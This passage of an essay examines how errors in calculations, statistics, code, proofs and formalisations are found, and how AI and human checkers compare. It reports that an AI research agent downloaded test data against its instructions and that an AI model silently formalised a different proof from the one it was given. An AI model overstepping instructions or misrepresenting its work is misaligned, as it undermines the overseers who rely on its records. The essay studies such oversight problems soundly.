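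A missing correction for distance was much harder to find than the other errors. Radiation gets weaker with distance, and in these calculations the machine's output is specified at a point slightly farther from the source than the point being treated. Without the correction, the patient gets 3% to 6.5% too much radiation. Nusrat made 20 worksheets that left it out. Every number in them followed correctly from the formulas shown, so redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

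Three of the strongest models identified the missing adjustment in all 20 worksheets, while three weaker models accepted between 16 and 18 of them. GPT-6 Luna made the adjustment in 17 of its own 20 calculations but identified that it was missing in only 4 of the worksheets. People who rely on checking being easy would expect the reverse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the adjustment out of all 20 of its own calculations. When given only the results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones.

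Even Claude Opus 5.5, which made the adjustment in all of its own calculations, accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when it had no worksheet. Nusrat chose this test after noticing the error in the main results, and it covers only one type of calculation, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But it shows that a model that can get an answer right can still accept somebody else's wrong answer.

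Nusrat's answer key had a similar flaw. Two programs, written separately from the same specification, agreed on 60,000 calculations to within a tiny rounding error. But the specification departed from the official report on radiation shielding in one rule and left another factor open, so the programs agreed on answers that the report doesn't always support. The grader rejected nine calculations by the four best models, and four of the nine followed the report. When producers make almost no errors, even a very good checker can be wrong in about half of its rejections. Medical physicists try to avoid shared mistakes by requiring the second calculation to use a different method and different data.

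### When the paper doesn't report enough

A checker who can't redo a measurement can sometimes check it against the laws of physics. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) use software to build a database of crystal properties from published papers. The software made most of the errors they study, but the same checks would work on an author's mistakes. In one record, the software stored 10.73 picometres per volt for how much a crystal deforms in an electric field. Two other constants extracted from the same paper imply a value of 103. The stored value was wrong because the software had misread the unit.

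To measure how well this kind of check works, Manoj and colleagues simulated a scientific literature with about 1,300 records, 15% of them wrong. In 40% of the records, they included two other quantities whose product had to equal the main value. When the check reported an error, it was right 99.8% of the time. It caught 82% of the errors in records that included the extra quantities, but only 33% of all errors, because most records lacked them. The 33% depends on the researchers' choice of 40%, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the check would find in real papers. Collecting more data might improve a paper without making it easier to check in this way, unless the authors also report the related quantities.

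Comparing papers that report the same quantity also helps. In the simulation this caught 58% of the errors, but it needed at least three reports, and just over half of the materials had only one. Comparison can't check results that nobody has measured before, which are often the reason for writing a paper.

The researchers also examined 112 real values that their software had accepted from three papers, and found that 30 were defective. Simple checks, mostly of whether the crystal's symmetry allowed such a value, caught 21. Seven of the nine they missed were correct numbers with the wrong label. The other two had the wrong unit, and their related constants were incomplete or mislabelled.

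Papers written by AI agents also contain correct numbers in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* argues that checking whether a reported number appears somewhere in an agent's output will miss the errors that matter most, because a misattributed number does appear there. People make this mistake too. In *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024), the Los Angeles Times reported that the researchers had found toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 items. R&D World gives the paper's own figure as 17 in 20, which is also 85%, so the newspaper seems to have applied the percentage to the wrong total. No arithmetic check would have caught this, since 173 of 203 items is a possible count.

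### The right sum for the wrong test

Checking a statistical claim often takes more than recalculating a number. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a test in which AI agents reviewing student projects were good at catching technical faults but overlooked questions of interpretation and context. Human checkers can be wrong too. Suppose an agent and a person check the same 100 statistical claims, each with one right verdict, and disagree on 14. At least one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates average at least 7%. Any mistakes they share would raise that average.

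Errors in the choice of test are harder to find, because the reported numbers can all be consistent with one another. Suppose researchers measure how far a drug lowers the blood pressure of ten patients, ten times each. The average fall across the 100 measurements is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Treating the measurements as independent gives t(99) = 3.00, p = .003. Statcheck would recalculate the p-value and find nothing wrong.

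But if each patient's ten readings are nearly identical, the researchers have only ten independent measurements. The right calculation gives t(9) = 0.95 and p = 0.37, so the study provides almost no evidence that the drug works. A reader can suspect the problem if the paper mentions that there were only ten patients, but needs the data to find out how similar the readings were. Early research on whether basketball players have a "hot hand" had a subtler statistical problem, because the arithmetic was correct but the measure was biased.

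An inconsistent p-value is therefore easy to find and confirm, but spotting a consistent p-value that comes from the wrong test may take a reader who understands both statistics and the experiment. Rerunning the analysis of the blood-pressure data by patient would take a few minutes, but it is difficult to realise that the analysis needs to be run that way.

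## Errors in code and data

The methods section of a paper describes what the authors meant their program to do, and the results section gives the program's output. If the program does something else, the paper can still be internally consistent, as Reinhart and Rogoff's was. Recalculating p-values and averages doesn't help much in finding such errors, since a faulty program usually does correct arithmetic on the wrong quantity.

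A bug that crashes a program rarely reaches a published paper, because researchers have to fix it before they get any results. The bugs that get through produce believable numbers.

### A bug without an error message

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a project by statistics students at the University of Michigan. The students modelled an epidemic in which people who recover later lose their immunity and can be infected again. In their equations, the number of people who lose immunity each day depends on how many have recovered, but their code uses the number infected instead.

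Suppose 1,000 people are infected, 4,000 have recovered, and a recovered person has a 1% chance of losing immunity each day. About 40 people should become susceptible again that day, but the code applies the 1% to the infected instead of the recovered and moves about 10. Because 10 is a plausible number, the program keeps running.

Modellers usually estimate rates like this 1% by searching for the values that best match the reported cases, and the search can hide the bug. If the search settles on 4%, the program moves the correct 40 people a day. The model then roughly fits the data, and the modellers conclude that immunity lasts 25 days on average when it really lasts 100. The fit won't be perfect, because the ratio of infected to recovered people changes during an epidemic, but imperfect fits are normal, so this one wouldn't lead anyone to the faulty line.

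A second bug in the code added the people who lost immunity to the susceptible group without subtracting them from the recovered group, so in the example the population grows by 10 people a day. A programmer could catch this by testing whether the total across all groups stays the same. The test wouldn't catch the first bug, because moving the wrong number of people between groups doesn't change the total.

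The students' classmates reviewed the project with access to the code and missed the first bug. All four AI reviewers found it, but only two noticed the second. Of the other two, one proposed fixing only the first bug, which in the example would make the population grow by 40 people a day instead of 10. The other proposed subtracting newly recovered people from the recovered group as well. If 100 people recovered that day, the group would shrink by 140 when it should grow by 60. Finding the faulty line was easier for these systems than repairing it.

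### Reading, rerunning, rebuilding, repeating

Reading the code is the easiest way to find the immunity bug, provided the reader looks closely at the right line among possibly thousands.

Rerunning a study's code doesn't reveal a mistake in the code, because the program makes the same mistake again. It can reveal that a published number doesn't come from the published code, or that a file is missing. It also takes fairly little time and money when the files are complete. In an experiment by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, teams of about three people took 82 minutes on average to reproduce a few chosen results, or roughly four hours of work per team. The organisers had already made sure that the code would run. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026),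 which reports the experiment, cites an average cost of $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association.

Data and code files are often incomplete. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

Rebuilding the analysis from the raw data means writing new code from the paper's description. This would probably expose the immunity bug, since a second programmer is unlikely to confuse the same two groups, but it takes much longer. For *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a team spent about 45 hours rebuilding the analysis in one 1996 paper by hand. They found that the paper did not specify some details, such as how to construct its scale of racism, and warned that a checker might choose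 whichever version matched the published numbers. A checker who does this hasn't tested the result independently. An AI system did about as well as the team, and better on some of the tables. Rebuilding can take far more than 45 hours. In *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, five teams spent several hundred hours between them reproducing published trial results, including the time needed to understand the data.

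When an attempt to reproduce a result gives a different answer, someone still has to find out why. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on American cancer records. By the researchers' main standard, it reproduced 77% exactly or nearly so, came close on another 3.5%, and failed on 420. The researchers traced 60% of the failures to problems with the data, 11% to analyses that the papers didn't describe fully enough, and 11% to the agent's own mistakes. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a paper contains an error. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that an agent called Faraday failed to replicate several results that its developers are confident are sound.

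Some errors in data collection, such as a badly calibrated instrument, can leave no trace in the files, and a checker can then find them only by repeating the experiment. In that case, checking takes about as much work as the original research, because the checker has to recruit patients or grow cells again. When a study uses existing public data, rebuilding the analysis alone can take nearly as much work as the original study, because the analysis was most of that work.

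### What AI reviewers found in student projects

The epidemic model was one of 72 projects from a graduate course on data that change over time. Groups of two or three students each spent about two weeks on a project and submitted a report with its code. About five classmates reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their comments and added more. In April and May 2026, Lee and colleagues had four AI agents review the same projects. All four used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could read and run the code. One had only basic instructions, and the others also had written guidance, such as a checklist for this type of model.

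Each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the problems that people had raised, and most of what the agents reported was new. The agent without guidance made 1,070 points across the 72 projects, and people had raised only 175 of them. A separate AI system matched the agents' points to people's. The researchers checked a sample of its matches and judged 75% clearly right and 7% wrong.

Many of the new points concerned code that ran normally but computed the wrong thing. Some programs read the data in reverse date order, and some assumed 365 trading days in a year when there are about 252. One group compared a disease model with a version that also included immigration, but their code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so they had almost certainly compared the original model with itself. Only the agent without guidance found this error, and the researchers confirmed it by reading the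 code.

Guidance changed what the agents looked for but didn't clearly increase how many of the human reviewers' points they found. In about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021, an agent with the checklist complained that the students hadn't compared their model with a simpler one. The agent without the checklist never raised this as a separate major problem there, but it was better at noticing bugs specific to one project. Detailed instructions helped Claude Code much more in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, perhaps because they prompted it to run programs, whereas agents given a student's code seem to have examined it without much prompting.

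All four agents missed 271 of the problems that people had raised. More than half were about what the statistics meant or whether the argument made sense. For example, one group found that very different values of a parameter fitted their data equally well, and blamed the fitting procedure. A reviewer pointed out that the data might not contain enough information to determine the parameter.

Another project's data included a huge one-day jump in COVID cases in Georgia. A student reviewer searched the news and found that about 12,000 of the cases came from a single facility that was catching up on its reporting. The code handled the data correctly, so nobody could have found the problem by running code. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, which had no internet access.

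It is unclear how many of the agents' additional points were right. Lee and colleagues confirmed several serious ones but did not confirm most of the rest. The agent without guidance made about 15 points per project, the most it was allowed. In one confirmed case, all the agents noticed that some students had used the wrong method to calculate the uncertainty in their estimates, but they exaggerated how much it mattered.

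### People with and without ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI trained language models, which it called critics, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues reported that the critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic did alone, and caught about as many bugs. These results were encouraging for Leike's plan to have AI systems help people check AI work, but the code came from chatbot answers, not from research projects with their own data.

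The Institute for Replication's experiment, also in 2024, was closer to research. Brodeur and colleagues divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The organisers already knew of coding errors in the studies but hadn't made them public. Teams had seven hours to reproduce some of the results, look for errors, and propose further tests of the conclusions.

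Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the third group, ChatGPT led the work, and the human members weren't supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the claims the team was checking. The table shows averages per team.

| | People only | People using ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
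| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |

Teams that used ChatGPT found less than half as many major errors as teams without it. The other differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did especially well, so the human-only advantage may not be as general as the averages suggest. Brodeur and colleagues also raise the possibility that some researchers tried less hard when they had an assistant.

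Nearly all the teams without AI reproduced the published results, even though the studies contained known coding errors. Finding those errors was much harder. Across all three groups, teams missed 85% of them on average, and the researchers' estimates imply that even the human-only teams missed nearly 80%, despite having the data, the code and most of a working day. Checking therefore looks much harder than the 82 minutes it took to rerun the code would suggest, and the result counts against the view that finding a bug takes little work once the files are available.

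The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to current AI systems. There is much better evidence from 2026 on rerunning code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two coding agents on the original data and code for 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93% of the 221 tasks and got everything right for 78% of the papers, partly because it could repair broken file paths and missing software. OpenAI's Codex completed 62% of the tasks. But the test measured whether the agents could obtain the published numbers, and an agent can obtain all of them without fixing any bugs in the code.

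### Auditing an AI researcher's records

An AI system that does research can keep a far more complete record than a person usually does. DiscoveryAgent, a system developed mainly at Stanford, saves every request, result and version of its code. Scientists can question an "audit agent", a second AI system that searches these records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well this works.

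In the automated test, they took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol then judged whether the records supported each claim. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if recall and precision are both high. Rejecting all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the GPT-5.6 Sol auditor probably rejected very few when it didn't have the records.

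This fits the prediction that code and data make such errors much easier to find, but how the records are organised also matters. Auditors did worse with the records of two other AI research systems. In one case, the altered report left out a warning that the system had used the same data to choose its model and to test it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

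Half the claims in this test were false. If the auditor's recall and precision in the test were both 96.5%, only about 36% of its rejections would be correct when one claim in 50 was false. The planted errors were also all mismatches between the report and the records. If DiscoveryAgent had introduced the immunity bug and accurately reported the resulting number, the records would have supported the claim.

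The human study had only eight participants, all machine-learning researchers. Each had an hour to find errors in the same AI-written paper, which contained 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and its code and weren't allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the audit agent and the full records. Queen and colleagues removed the easiest errors beforehand, along with some that would have been almost impossible to find in the time.

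The four participants with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, and the four without it found 0.25. Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many, but the second group found only one error in total. If it had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The difference is probably real, since it is large and both groups had the same paper, but the study can't separate the effect of the AI's help from that of the extra records. Even with the AI and the records, participants found only about 10% of the planted errors. Of the 33 problems they reported, 14 matched a planted error. The others may have been false alarms or real flaws in the paper.

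Audits also turned up errors that nobody had planted. In a project on predicting the effects of mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data against its instructions. An audit agent identified the round of work in which this happened, so the researchers could resume from an earlier version.

In a project on immune cells, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify genes that were copies of a common ancestor. Its code grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as related, although that prefix is a naming convention and doesn't indicate common ancestry. The code ran without trouble, and the mistake undermined the conclusion of that round of research until a later audit found it.

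## Errors in proofs

A mathematical proof has no data behind it and usually no code, so in principle everything a checker needs is on the page. In practice, authors leave out steps that they expect experts to fill in, because a proof that spelled out everything would be many times longer. A referee who reads "by a standard argument" has to know the argument, work it out for this case and check that it holds.

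A single false step can leave the whole result unproved, whereas one wrongly recorded answer in a survey of 200 people hardly changes the average. If a proof has 200 essential steps and the author gets each one right 99.9% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Some errors are easy to repair, but after Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem failed, mathematicians did not find a correct one until 1976.

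AI systems also leave gaps of this kind. In First Proof, a challenge begun in early 2026, mathematicians posed ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers they hadn't published. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote for three of the questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one important claim that the model hadn't justified. In one proof, the model called its starting point "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the argument followed correctly from that starting point, but it was false and was what the question was testing.

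Checking the citations wouldn't have helped, because the model hadn't cited anything for the claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a model whether the claim has any support. It caught unjustified claims in four of the eight proofs, but the other four contained no such phrase. In one of those, the model had applied a real theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so these figures don't show how often current systems make such errors.

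Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had shown how difficult checking can be. The AI systems used technical vocabulary correctly while making mistakes that nobody who understood the words would make. Referees are usually right to trust an author's fluency when the author is a person. This is an example of Bowkis and colleagues' warning that AI systems will make mistakes reviewers aren't looking for.

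### Four years of refereeing

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after about six years of work, part of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the theoretical part in 2005.

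Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write the whole argument as a formal proof, which he expected to take 20 person-years. He and more than 20 collaborators finished in August 2014. Along the way, Hales published a list of corrections to the original text, none of which undermined the theorem.

Two people produced the proof of Kepler's conjecture in six years. Twelve referees spent four years checking it without finishing, and the formal check took eleven years. The referees had other jobs, so these years aren't directly comparable, and few proofs depend on so much computation. But checking this proof clearly took at least as much work as producing it.

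### What models find in preprints

*K2-Horizon* describes MathErrataBench, a test of how well AI systems check ordinary written mathematics. Its developers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence collected 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating approximate answers. They recorded 717 issues in these preprints and found most of them through the authors' corrections in later versions, so the errors are natural. Typos didn't count as issues unless they made something in the mathematics false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported.

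Eleven models read each paper once and listed the issues they saw. Another model then decided which of the recorded issues each list contained.

| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| A step in a proof doesn't follow | 210 | 53% |
| A necessary condition is missing or doesn't hold | 173 | 44% |
| The text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| A theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
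| An algorithm is faulty | 75 | 36% |
| Another statement is false | 35 | 32% |

Models did best when they could compare a theorem with its proof, or one step of a proof with the next. They did worse on missing conditions, where the paper has no false sentence to point to, and on overclaims in the surrounding text, such as a claim of faster convergence than the analysis supports.

GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, and no other model found more than 54%. It also found 45 of the 47 serious issues, meaning those that an author could not fully repair without writing an essentially new proof or greatly weakening the result. This is encouraging for readers who only want to know whether a paper's mathematics holds up.

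Some of Astra's lead may come from reporting more issues. It listed about 15 per paper, while the other models listed between 2 and 7. The developers didn't penalise extra reports because their record of issues is incomplete. Astra made about 3,000 reports in total and found 555 of the recorded issues, so roughly four reports in five matched nothing in the record. Nobody has established how many of those were false alarms, but in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, judges rejected most mathematical reports on machine-learning papers. Even at 20 minutes a report, a person would need five hours per paper to go through Astra's list.

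Astra found every recorded issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. All eleven models missed the same 72 issues, of which 57 were minor and one was serious. These results may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the corrected versions of the papers were public and some models may have seen them in training.

### Errors that expert reviewers missed

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, each of which has a definite answer, and other experts reviewed them. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting.

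That estimate was much too low. In a May 2026 notice, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing a corrected set. In June it revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* by Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), so 147 problems, or 42%, had errors. AI systems therefore found many of the errors, which people then confirmed.

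In spring 2026, Stump and 48 other mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. Several contributors found their own mistakes when they had to write out a full solution. An AI review of the collection then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the removal of three questions. Later the contributors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

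In those three cases the model exposed the error by solving the problem, which a weaker model might not have managed. The Leipzig corrections show that models had become good enough at producing answers to catch the experts' mistakes, not that finding errors takes less skill than producing answers.

### Proofs that a program checks

Many formal proofs are written in Lean, a language with a small program, the kernel, that checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A formal proof has to contain any standard argument that a written proof would only refer to, or use a theorem that the kernel has already checked, often from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The kernel will not accept any proof of a false lemma. Running the check takes some computing time but no mathematical skill.

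*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in earlier versions of Lean that made some proofs appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked them. At least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

A larger risk is a misformalisation, a formal statement that doesn't say what the mathematician meant. The kernel can't detect one.

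Some misformalisations come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives. The ordinary rule that (a − b) + b = a is then false, since (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3. Others leave out a condition or include conditions that contradict each other. If the conditions are contradictory, the theorem applies to nothing and a prover can derive any conclusion from them.

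Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a program could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many problems appear in several variants, so there are fewer distinct faults.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

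A faulty statement can be false, or it can be true but easier than the one the mathematician intended. Nobody can prove a false statement, so repeated failure, or a counterexample, tends to expose it. An easier statement is more dangerous because somebody can prove it, and the kernel will accept the proof.

This happened with a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One case of it is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. Erdős asked the same question about every collection of numbers that meets a certain condition, which 3, 4 and 7 do. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that the answer is yes.

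But the statement allowed the sums to use 1, the zeroth power of every number, which makes the problem much easier. In order, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The condition on the starting numbers guarantees that each is at most one more than the sum of all those before it (the numbers before 16, for example, add up to 26), so there are never any gaps. The first three numbers make every total up to 3, adding the 3 extends this to 6, adding the 4 extends it to 10, and the pattern continues forever.

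The version that Erdős and three colleagues posed in 1996 allows only powers beyond a chosen size in the sums, which rules out the 1s that this argument needs to start. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it settled the easier problem. The difference didn't come from translating the problem into Lean, because the wording on the public list of Erdős's problems also allowed the 1s. Somebody who knew the 1996 paper could have spotted the difference, but Lean's kernel had no way to detect it.

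### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

Misformalisation is common even among experts who take great care. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, took ten months to translate the main theorems of 50 papers, without their proofs, into Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement for missing conditions, odd special cases and departures from the original paper, and sometimes consulted its authors.

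They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit every statement against the paper. They encouraged the models to test special cases and look for a quick proof or disproof, either of which would suggest that the statement was wrong. The audit found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers. For 11, it found mistakes in the formal statement that the human reviewers had missed. For the other 7, it found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption.

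The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. For example, one theorem fails if a set is empty, and another holds for polynomials of degree 3 or higher but not for degree 2. Experts in these fields assume such conditions without noticing, which is why the papers passed refereeing at a leading journal. Lean checks every statement exactly as written, so translation into Lean reveals the omissions.

Before releasing the collection, Browning and colleagues fixed every error the audit had found, and by October 2026 nobody had reported another misformalisation. The result is good evidence that AI systems can help people check formal statements. Human review alone had left 22% of the statements wrong.

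By 2 October 2026, FormalConjectures, a larger collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. For a newer test of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 from this collection and had AI formalise the other 18. It warns that some of those 18 may contain errors.

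Teams using AI are quickly proving correct statements. Within seven weeks of the *Annals* collection going live on a public leaderboard, they had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of its 50 theorems. But Browning and colleagues chose mainly the statements from 207 papers that were easiest to translate. They rated 74 of the others as hard to translate or as a major research project, and attempted none of them. In several fields, including symplectic geometry, Mathlib still lacks the definitions needed to state typical theorems, so a reader has to rely on the written proof.

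### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and had been open for about 90 years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that such a breakdown can occur. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalisation.

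According to company figures in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and a second model took another 17 hours to formalise it. Formalising therefore took about a fifth as long as proving, whereas for Kepler's problem it took almost twice as long as proving.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and comes from a different calculation. The formula and argument used to bound the effect of pressure also differ.

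They use a problem from school algebra to show how easily a model can formalise a different proof from the one it was given. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it, even though the submitted proof was wrong.

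Similarly, if the four-derivative estimate in OpenAI's paper were false, the Lean check would not reveal it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that anything in the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but want mathematicians to referee the written proof as they would any other.

They also prove that no method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is in general harder than deciding whether a program stops. Like Turing's theorem, this result doesn't imply that any particular case is hard, and mathematicians can ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means.

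By early November, Hansen still thought the Lean code was a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians had been trying to follow the written argument since September. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the written argument has much less.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. An engineer who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if the final statement is right. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper can't assume anyone has checked it. People who supervise AI systems doing research are more like the mathematician, because they usually learn what a system has done by reading its own account.

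### Hundreds of other results

OpenAI's results since the summer differ in how much anyone can check by machine. OpenAI used Lean to formalise the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, and took responsibility for their correctness. The repository with the Navier–Stokes proof also includes a formalisation of a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

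More than half of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October have no formal proof, so readers have to check them by following the argument. For the rest, Browning and colleagues' experience suggests that an AI audit could find many of the mismatches between formal statements and manuscripts, and that skipping the audit would be unwise.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the AI's output on two of them, and experts could then start working out what the results mean. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating a needle in as little space as possible. The other disproves a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be.

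The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem about it has two parts, and OpenAI claimed to have solved the part that asks whether the theory is mathematically sound. At first it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside physicists assessed it. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

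The physicists checked that the formal statement in Lean corresponds to the problem. They published the formalisation, which runs to about a million lines, but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They finished about two weeks after the announcement, although they may have started earlier. Hales's referees were still only 99% certain after four years. The physicists didn't have to follow the argument, but their verdict depends on whether they read the formal statement and its definitions correctly, which other people can now check.

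## Errors of concept and omission

A formal proof can be flawless and still prove a different theorem from the one the mathematician intended. Similarly, researchers can conduct an empirical study carefully and report it accurately without supporting their claim.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a tutoring program teaches children to reason. They report that 200 children who signed up scored 12 points higher at the end of the year than 200 who didn't, and conclude that schools should enrol everyone. The arithmetic is right, the p-value is tiny and the code does what the paper describes. But the test consists of puzzles like those in the program, so it may measure practice. Children who sign up for extra lessons are probably keener than the others and might have scored higher anyway. The study has no evidence about children who would have to be made to attend. The paper also omits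 another 80 children who signed up and then dropped out, mostly because they found the lessons too hard.

The choice of test and the comparison with children who hadn't signed up are conceptual errors, the recommendation goes beyond the data, and the missing 80 children are an omission. Every number in the results is correct. To notice the faults, a reader has to think about things the paper doesn't discuss, such as why some children sign up.

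### Heads after heads

Basketball players, coaches and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in the "hot hand". In their main experiment, 26 college players took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they were expected to make about half. After three or more hits in a row, the players made 49% of their next shots on average, and after three or more misses they made 45%. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The psychologists concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and their study became a standard demonstration that people see patterns in randomness.

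Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a bias in the measure. The psychologists had assumed that a player without a hot hand would, on average, do equally well after hits and after misses. That assumption is false for the average they calculated, although it seems obvious.

Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. Each time the coin lands heads, someone writes down the next flip, and at the end they calculate the share of recorded flips that were heads.

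| Sequence | Recorded flips | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely. Two have no recorded flips, and the average proportion of heads over the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + ½ + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The flips are independent, and 4 of the 8 recorded flips in the table are heads. The average is below half because it gives the six sequences equal weight, even though HHT and HHH have two recorded flips each and the others have one. Those two sequences contain three of the four recorded heads.

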